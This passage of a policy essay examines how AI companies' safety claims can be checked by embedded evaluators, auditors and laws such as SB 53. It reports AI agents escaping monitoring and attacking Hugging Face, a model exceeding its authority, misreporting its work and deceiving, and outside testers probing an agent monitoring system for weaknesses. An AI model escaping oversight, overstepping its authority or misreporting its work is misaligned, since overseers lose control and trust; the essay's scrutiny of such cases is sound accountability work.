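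Anthropic also gave up its veto, though it can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR can publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

METR's first big assessment under this kind of access came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

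METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The range of estimates helps explain why METR called it plausible, but not certain, that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's threshold. Working inside the company let outsiders measure this uncertainty, though not remove it.

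METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. These redactions were much heavier than Anthropic's narrower October redaction terms would suggest, which may be because the work began two months before Anthropic announced those terms. The next assessment will be a better test of them.

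OpenAI has also given evaluators access, though for shorter periods. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new ones. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. OpenAI also let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and later let SecureBio do the same with GPT-6.2 Astra.

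backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* summarises a joint exercise in which Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review private evidence on whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could publish. The exercise covered more companies than Anthropic's arrangement, but it concerned only one kind of risk and did not give METR a standing presence at the companies.

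In its scaling policy, Anthropic promises to delay some models if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, but it can't see competitors' unreleased models. METR, an evaluator that works with several companies, has seen some of them. It can't simply tell Anthropic what it has seen, because only the researchers directly involved may know about a company's unreleased models, which they refer to by codename (METR, 2026). But the companies could agree to let METR tell Anthropic only whether a competitor is close behind.

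### The four layers of the White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September extends the idea of outside checks to all of them, at least in principle. According to Mascellino, the two-page document describes four layers:

1. The company has internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. These cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and the company should make sure its models don't break into other systems.
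2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The internal team resembles the one Schuett (2023) recommended in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, which would continually assess how a company manages risk, report directly to the board and be independent of senior management. Without such a team, directors learn about risks mainly from the executives whose decisions they are supposed to oversee.

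Mascellino's account doesn't mention the reports going to anyone beyond the board. It also mentions no deadline for hiring an auditor, no duty to publish the findings and no penalty for a company that does neither. If the accord has none of these, a company could hire an auditor next year, show the findings only to its directors and still keep its word. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

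It isn't clear whether the accord is a pledge, which a company could break, or only a recommendation. Anthropic wrote in October that the companies had "pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". Basu summed up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

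### Can a company choose its own checker?

A bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisor, an important difference that Amodei's comparison with banking leaves out. SE Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR isn't independent, doesn't have enough staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke.

Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the accountants' standard.

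METR can reply that it doesn't depend on Anthropic for money. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic paid METR nothing for the assessment but let it use Anthropic's models for free, which it did mostly to analyse data. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It has also published conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic, including that the February report didn't support its own conclusion. This is good evidence that METR doesn't automatically approve Anthropic's claims, though friendship could still influence which questions it thinks of asking.

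The same defence is harder to make for Accenture. Anthropic's October update requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Accenture is too big to need Anthropic's money to survive, but it earns fees by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when its clients trust the models. Anthropic acknowledged in September that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

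Gyges's point about authority has no good answer under a voluntary system. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, and evaluators who know this may soften parts of their reports without being asked. Amodei included embedded evaluators among the five things he wants Congress to put into law, which could take that decision away from the company. Until then, Anthropic could promise to keep METR's access until a stated date and to let METR publish its own account if the arrangement ended early, which would at least make it obvious if Anthropic had removed a critic.

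### Redactions, and secrecy as a safety measure

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions in METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted version or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

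White said the information was withheld because it was commercially sensitive and because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The second reason is itself an appeal to safety, since Anthropic thinks the industry is moving too fast. It is plausible, because a rival that learned how Anthropic speeds up its research could copy its methods. But a company that cared only about profit would redact the same pages, so readers can't tell from the redactions which reason mattered more.

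METR's right to comment is a partial answer. METR can tell readers that a conclusion depends on something they can't see, and its November assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where evidence is missing. When a company redacts its own report, readers may not be able to tell whether a redacted passage contains a customer's name or a failed test.

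It would help more if a second team also read the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so another team might reach a different conclusion even if everyone involved was honest. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards and sometimes to regulators, and letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

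Anthropic could also publish a hash of the unredacted assessment, as it did for the software flaws that Mythos found. Secrets about AI research lose their value quickly, so Anthropic might be able to release the full text in two years. Readers could then use the hash to check that nobody had altered the text.

Companies have reason to worry about sharing secrets with small non-profits. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. These incidents are a good reason to have evaluators read secret material on the company's own computers, but a much weaker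 reason to keep it from them altogether.

### Too few people to do the checking

Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of work for one person. That is very little for judging how fast one of the world's leading AI companies is improving its models. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so if it consistently misses something, the public may miss the same thing about most of the industry.

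Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme to produce more auditors, and consortia so that no single organisation has to understand biology, hacking and corporate governance. Accenture's money may help increase the number of auditors. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A large team of consultants working from a checklist might have missed the miscounted survey answer.

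### Certifying the procedure

The external auditor in the White House accord assesses whether a company's controls are working. If the auditor only checks that a monitoring system is switched on and that somebody reads its alerts, a company could pass with a system that misses the most dangerous behaviour. Brundage and colleagues also warn against audits turning into "a checkbox exercise".

Auditors can't check a safety claim by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. A company with a 2% chance of causing one each year, which most people would consider far too high, would still have about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. A clean record over a decade would therefore be weak evidence that the company was safe, and evidence from a catastrophe would come too late to be useful.

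Auditors can test the parts of a procedure that would fail often enough to measure. Brundage and colleagues want them to choose their own measures for this, not merely confirm the results of tests that the company picked. In the three-week exercise at OpenAI, for example, the two outsiders tried to find out what the monitoring system would miss, and found weaknesses that an inspector with a list of required features would probably have overlooked.

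## When a false safety statement has legal consequences

An evaluator who finds that a company has misdescribed its tests can publish the finding, but can't fine the company or make it change anything. Courts and regulators can, if the law covers the statement.

### Puffery and material fact

American courts distinguish a misstatement of *material fact* from *puffery*, which is praise too vague for a sensible person to rely on. A fact is material if a reasonable investor or customer would probably consider it important to their decision. For example, "the best coffee in town" is puffery, but "our coffee contains no caffeine" is a claim of fact that matters to a customer whose doctor has forbidden caffeine.

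In 2017, Hewlett-Packard (HP) won a case brought by a pension fund that owned its shares and argued that the company had misled investors about its ethics. HP had revised its code of conduct after a spying scandal in 2006, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly championed the new code. He resigned in 2010 when an investigation found breaches of the code, including inaccurate expense reports. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled for HP because a code of conduct describes what a company aspires to and doesn't promise that everyone there lives up to it. By the same reasoning, an AI company that calls safety "the heart of everything we do" has probably said nothing that a court could find false, even if its staff skip half their tests.

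Specific claims carry more legal risk. Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser, told the public that it used AI to analyse clients' data and pick investments. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Delphia had no such capability, and in March 2024 the firm agreed to pay $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

Vague safety claims carry less legal risk than specific ones. Suppose two companies each skip a biological weapons test before a launch. One had advertised "rigorous testing", and the other had said it gives every model a 200-question biological weapons test. Only the second has clearly said something false. A lawyer protecting a company will be tempted to delete the details that would let outsiders check its promises.

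Adding "we believe" to a safety statement doesn't always protect a company from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about documents used to sell shares, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A share prospectus that says "we believe this model is safe" could mislead in the same way if nobody had tested the model. This rule may soon matter to OpenAI and Anthropic as they prepare to sell shares.

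Liability is harder to establish when the false statement is about a motive. In *Virginia Bankshares* (1991), the Supreme Court accepted that directors who give shareholders false reasons for a decision can be liable. But the shareholders had to show both that the directors had a hidden motive and that the statement was misleading about its subject, which in that case was the value of their shares. If a company says it withheld a model because the model failed its safety tests, and the model did fail them, a shareholder who proves that the true motive was cost may still lose.

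### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53 requires companies to publish certain statements and holds them to what they wrote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations.

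AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds, what it does when a model might cause a catastrophe, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of these. The company can change its framework but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

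By the day it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Under such a rule, Google would have had to publish Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety results at launch instead of weeks later, if the model was large enough to be covered.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such a statement about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a chief executive sincerely calls a model harmless without having had anyone test it, the statement is made in good faith but probably isn't reasonable, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply.

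The ban covers exaggerating a danger as well as hiding one. A company that invents a biological danger to make its model sound powerful has made a false statement about catastrophic risk.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while the bill was in progress. The penalty applies only to large developers, and for the smallest of them, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller developers are also banned from making false statements, but they don't face this fine.

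SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of what executives say about safety. It covers only foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. OpenAI said it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its authority and misreported its work. Unless those faults could have led to harm on that scale, SB 53 would not punish OpenAI for misdescribing them. OpenAI also never had to publish GPT-6.1's results, because that duty begins only when a company makes a model available to outsiders. A company can therefore cite safety as its reason for withholding a model without publishing the evidence.

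SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law does make enforcement somewhat easier by protecting employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report violations, and by requiring companies to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years.

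### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have added those safeguards before the release.

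OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, citing indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy.

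Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already scored highest in the world on measures of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

If the safeguards were missing, OpenAI avoided a breach only if it is right about both the wording and the model. The Midas Project reads the wording as requiring the safeguards however autonomous the model was, while OpenAI reads it as requiring them only if the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI couldn't measure directly.

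OpenAI's claim of ambiguity might also protect it less than it seems. The good-faith exception covers statements, so it could excuse OpenAI for telling Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance", even if that was wrong. But SB 53 separately penalises a company that fails to follow its framework, and the exception doesn't apply to that. If OpenAI's clarification was in fact a change to the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

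The attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating. No ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December 2026, so there is no official answer on which reading is right. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to pick its own plan, follow it and be honest about it.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

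On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' July attack on Hugging Face. The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Under the unfair competition law, the state can act against business statements that are likely to deceive the public, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

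The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tightly controlled its experiments, with "robust monitoring" and secure test environments. But according to the complaint, OpenAI missed signs for weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices. He also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

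Part of the case could depend on whether the exact words OpenAI wrote before July count as puffery or fact. OpenAI can argue that "robust", like "rigorous", is an opinion about quality. That argument would be harder to make about a statement that a test environment was cut off from the internet, or that somebody was watching the agents at all times.

A lawsuit can also uncover evidence that companies don't volunteer. The complaint reveals that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case survives OpenAI's early objections, a judge can order the company to hand over more, including internal messages like those that came out in Musk's lawsuit.

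Other authorities are using general laws too. Florida sued OpenAI in June, contending that the company released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). In October, Duball mentioned reports that the Federal Trade Commission would probably escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). A federal AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November.

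### New York and the European Union

When New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 were still bills, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* compared them and found that both would ban false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act is voluntary, but a company that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and follow it. When the European Commission decides whether the company has met its duties under the Act, it can compare the company's conduct with that framework. Companies that don't sign still have those duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

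| Law | Rule about the company's own words | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Follow the published framework; make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk or compliance | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
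| EU, AI Act | Manage serious risks, with the code as one way to show it; give the Commission no misleading information | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to fine since 2 August 2026 |

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in Europe, hundreds of times the Californian maximum for one violation. But the European rule covers misleading information given to the regulator, so it doesn't apply to an executive who misleads a newspaper.

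### Does liability make companies say less?

The obvious objection is that a company can avoid liability by making no promises. If executives can be fined for false statements about catastrophic risk, their lawyers may tell them to stop talking about it. The public would then hear fewer warnings as well as fewer lies.

The fine itself seems too small to have much of this effect. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of failing to keep a detailed promise, and the attorney general has a 50% chance of finding out. At the maximum penalty, the expected fine would be $50,000. Legal fees, embarrassing documents and lawsuits from investors could cost far more, and the company's lawyers probably worry about those instead.

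The good-faith exception should also help honest speakers. An executive who says "our tests were inconclusive, but we think there is a real danger" is fairly safe from legal consequences if the tests were inconclusive, and safer than one who claims certainty on the same evidence. A law that pushes people to admit uncertainty makes them more accurate, though it may also encourage them to qualify a warning so heavily that nobody notices it.

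Supporters of SB 53 reply that it doesn't let companies stay silent. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would turn practices several companies already followed into duties, with penalties for breaking them. This is a good answer for the topics the law lists, but a company can address all of them and commit to very little. A statement such as "We assess biological risks with appropriate methods and apply proportionate safeguards" might satisfy the duty to publish and would be very hard to break. The law also doesn't require anyone to explain a cancelled launch to a newspaper, as Saachi Jain did.

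Courts could weaken the reply further. xAI has challenged a different California law, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj, xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. Companies could use the same arguments against duties to publish safety information. OpenAI and Anthropic published their training data summaries without suing.

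There isn't much evidence yet that liability has made frameworks vaguer. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025 already contained phrases like "may consider", so companies were writing vaguely without the threat of a fine. In February OpenAI interpreted its own framework in a way that narrowed what it had to do, but it may have meant that all along. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, having lobbied against the bill the year before. A company that feared being held to its words would be less likely to ask for this, unless it expected its rivals to suffer more. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

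The clearest change is at Anthropic, which now has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on 19 December that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law, which it did in the new framework. Anthropic wrote that the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months later, it openly dropped its best-known commitment, the pledge to pause, from the voluntary policy.

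The compliance framework covers hacking, nuclear and radiological threats. Williams and Freund found that the February version of the voluntary policy had dropped nuclear and radiological risks and no longer mentioned cyber operations. The legal document therefore covers more than the voluntary one on those subjects, which doesn't fit neatly with the conclusion that Anthropic moved its serious promises out of the law's reach. Anthropic also gives an innocent reason for the split in its scaling policy, which is that it wants to keep that document focused on the worst risks and handle other legal requirements separately. And SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic to drop the pause pledge from a legal framework too, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

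The split still affects what the state can enforce. If Anthropic breaks a promise made only in the scaling policy, it can argue that it has not broken the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. The attorney general could answer that the law defines a framework as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk, so the scaling policy counts as one whatever Anthropic calls it. No court has settled this. Either way, the ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk could apply if Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed the scaling policy.

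A company can avoid the uncertainty by putting a voluntary promise into its legal framework. Anthropic could do this with the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability research. The wait would fit there because SB 53 already requires the framework to cover risks from internal use. The attorney general could then seek a penalty if Anthropic started the research before the 14 days were over.

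## A vocabulary for stating safety reasons so that they can fail

Courts and evaluators can show that a safety reason is false only if it is specific enough to test. An executive who makes a promise needs to say who will do what, and when. An executive who explains a past decision needs to say what the company knew at the time and what else might have influenced the decision.

### Ten items

The list below is a proposal. It combines practices from engineering, advertising, intelligence work and science, none of which uses the whole list.

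1. The decision: what the company did, to which model, and from what date.
2. The hazard: who could come to harm, and how.
3. The evidence: what the company had when it decided, including results that pointed the other way.
4. The threshold: what result would have been acceptable, and when the company chose it.
5. The expected effect: how the decision changes the risk compared with a named alternative.
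6. Other reasons: anything else that favoured the same decision, such as cost or bad publicity.
7. Confidence: a number, attached to a prediction that somebody can check.
8. The *reversal condition*: the evidence on which the company would undo the decision.
9. A review date: the day on which the company will report what has happened since.
10. Who can check: a named outsider, and what that outsider can see.

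Companies already give some safety reasons that could be shown to be false. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. It said that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Security experts could dispute that claim because it describes something the model either can or can't do.

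Four weeks later OpenAI was much vaguer about GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported the phrase quoted in its headline and that the company saw high levels of deception in the model. "Didn't quite" suggests the model narrowly missed the bar, but "high levels" suggests it missed badly. Readers can't tell which without knowing where the bar was.

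Executives will probably be most reluctant to disclose their reasons other than safety. But a company that admits a launch would also be expensive has less to fear from a journalist who discovers the cost later.

A review date is easy to supply, but companies often leave it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will update the document as its processes and legal requirements change, a promise that sets no date. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that a formal review takes place at least every 12 months. That is better, but a yearly review of the policy may not revisit any particular decision made under it.

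### Safety cases and the search for good news

The items on evidence and expected effect come from the *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since adopted it in other areas, including cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A safety case has three parts, which Brundage and colleagues borrowed for AI: a claim, the evidence, and an argument that connects them.

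People tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Suppose ten testers spent a month trying to attack a network with the system's help, and failed. Somebody would still have to argue that criminals with more time and better tools would fail too.

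The best-known weakness of safety cases is confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop looking after finding enough. Engineers call the result "paper safety" because the document only justifies what the company was going to do anyway. Feakins and colleagues think AI companies risk this when they write the safety case after building the model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because planes don't crash during tests.

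The bias can also work in the opposite direction, when a company that wants to withhold a model searches its results for a bad one.

OpenAI has proposed a partial remedy. In September it described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" for its training runs. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, summarises the accompanying guidelines. After the training team finishes a safety case, someone else looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

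Its success will depend on whether dissenters ever change a decision. A company could show that they do by publishing the best objection to a decision alongside its own reason for it. If it withheld a model, for example, it would also publish the best case for releasing that model.

Decades of use show that engineers in dangerous industries find safety cases practical. It is harder to say how many accidents safety cases have prevented, because the same industries also have inspectors, licences and strict design rules.

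### What advertisers have to qualify

Regulators have dealt with a word much like "safe" before. In its Green Guides, the US Federal Trade Commission advises advertisers not to make broad, unqualified claims such as "green" or "eco-friendly", and to name the specific environmental benefit instead. For example, an advertiser might replace "green bottle" with "bottle made from 60% recycled plastic".

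The FTC (2010) tested how consumers understood the broad claims and found that people were likely to think an "eco-friendly" product had specific and far-reaching benefits, which few if any products have. When it issued the final version in 2012, the FTC explained that advertisers were very unlikely to be able to support every reasonable interpretation of such a claim.

"Safe" means different things to different people. A parent may think a safe chatbot is one that won't encourage a child to self-harm, while a bank may think it is one that won't leak customers' data. A company could have good evidence for one of these and none for the other. "Our filters blocked 98 of 100 requests for help with nerve agents" is less comforting than "our model is safe", but it is specific enough for listeners to know what the company is claiming.

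Two finer points in the Green Guides also apply to AI. Advertisers shouldn't draw attention to a small benefit, because people will assume it is a big one. And if a specific claim implies that the product is better for the environment overall, advertisers should consider whether the same feature does harm elsewhere. An AI company that withholds a model from customers for safety, but lets its own staff use it more, should mention both.

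The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), known as the Green Guides, explain that they don't bind the public. To act against an advertiser, the FTC has to use the general law against unfair or deceptive practices. The 2010 study is slightly discouraging, because people still read broad claims this way even though an earlier edition had warned that they do. Consumers hadn't learned to discount vague words, so it makes more sense to ask the speaker to be specific.

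### How likely is "likely"?

In March 1951 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) warned that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the office that wrote the warning, took this to mean about a 65% chance. *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018) quotes an account in which Kent then asked the members of the board responsible for such estimates what they had meant, and got answers ranging from 20% to 80%.

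In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) argued for giving a few key expressions fixed meanings. In his scale (reproduced in Caplan 2015), "almost certain" means 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" means 75%, give or take about 12. According to the CIA's introduction to the essay, Kent's efforts to put numbers on these judgements "did not prevail".

Several organisations have since defined their terms, but their definitions differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists three official meanings of "likely": 66 to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100% at the UN's climate panel, and 60 to 90% at NATO.

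Publishing a definition doesn't help much if people have to look it up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5 to 20%. If someone answered 1 to 15%, the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

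The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. Giving people a link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when they moved the mouse over the phrase, didn't help much. So an executive who says that a model will "likely" help hackers should put the number in the same sentence, not in an appendix.

Experts also disagree about these words, even within their own field. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study from Scotland, found that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less. The lowest answer was that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. This may be because even a 10% chance seems high when the result could kill someone. AI executives often talk about much worse outcomes than an avalanche, so their "likely" could mean a very wide range of probabilities.

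Stating confidence as a number also lets people check it against results. If a company makes 20 separate predictions with 70% confidence, about 14 should come true. If only 8 do, the company was almost certainly overconfident, because if each prediction really had a 70% chance, 8 or fewer would come true only about once in 200 tries. One failed prediction shows much less, since a 70% prediction should fail three times in ten.

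### Writing the prediction down first

A company that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can make any model pass or fail. Similarly, a scientist who measures 20 things and finds one interesting result can write the paper as if they had predicted it. In *preregistration*, researchers record their predictions and methods before they collect the data, so that readers can compare the plan with the paper.

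*The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024. Among those that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 61 of 134 preregistered studies (45.5%) and 608 of 1,072 others (56.7%). We would expect a lower rate in preregistered studies if preregistration stops researchers from inventing predictions after seeing the results, but the difference is small. Researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

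In 93 of the 134 preregistered studies, the hypothesis in the published article either differed from the one in the preregistration or was missing from it. Anyone could have noticed this by comparing each article with its preregistration, but the articles were published anyway.

Results from psychology are similarly mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on related topics and did not find that the preregistered ones had fewer positive results. But it also describes an earlier comparison involving *registered reports*, for which other scientists review the plan before anyone collects data. Of those, 44% had positive results, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. The reviewers may have improved the studies as well as held the authors to their plans, so writing the plan down may not explain the whole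 difference.

This suggests that AI companies should give their thresholds to somebody who will look at them again. OpenAI could have sent METR its thresholds for GPT-6.1 before testing began, and METR could have published them with the results. A threshold that nobody looks at again would probably do as little good as many of the plans in sports science.

### Phrases that rule nothing out

A quick way to test a phrase is to ask whether a company that had done the opposite could also have used it. A company could say "we acted responsibly" after any decision, so the phrase doesn't distinguish one decision from another.

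| Phrase | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "Responsible" | What would the company have refused to do? |
| "Robust safeguards" | Against whom, and how often do they fail? |
| "Out of an abundance of caution" | What was the danger, and what result would have been good enough to go ahead? |
| "When appropriate" | Who decides, and by what test? |
| "Sufficiently minimised" | How much risk can remain? |
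| "Didn't quite meet the bar" | Where was the bar, and how far below it was the model? |
| "Industry-leading" | Which companies did worse, and was the best of them good enough? |
| "We consulted outside experts" | Who were they, and what did they object to? |

Some of these come from real documents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "responsible pacing" without specifying what pace would be irresponsible, though the company promises concrete proposals soon. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to release a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what safeguards are needed, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. It is therefore clear who decides, but "sufficiently minimized" gives outsiders no threshold for checking the decision.

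Vague phrases do no harm in a heading or a first sentence if the details follow. "Out of an abundance of caution, we have delayed the launch by two weeks to repeat a test that failed in 3 of 50 runs" is a good statement, although its first six words are unnecessary.

### Rewriting the reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said that the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting its work. In a statement quoted by Ray, Saachi Jain added that OpenAI wanted its model development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or in customers' hands. The aim is reasonable, but OpenAI could have said the same if it had released the model.

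A fuller statement might look like this. The test figures, limits, dates, METR's role and the admission about publicity are all illustrative.

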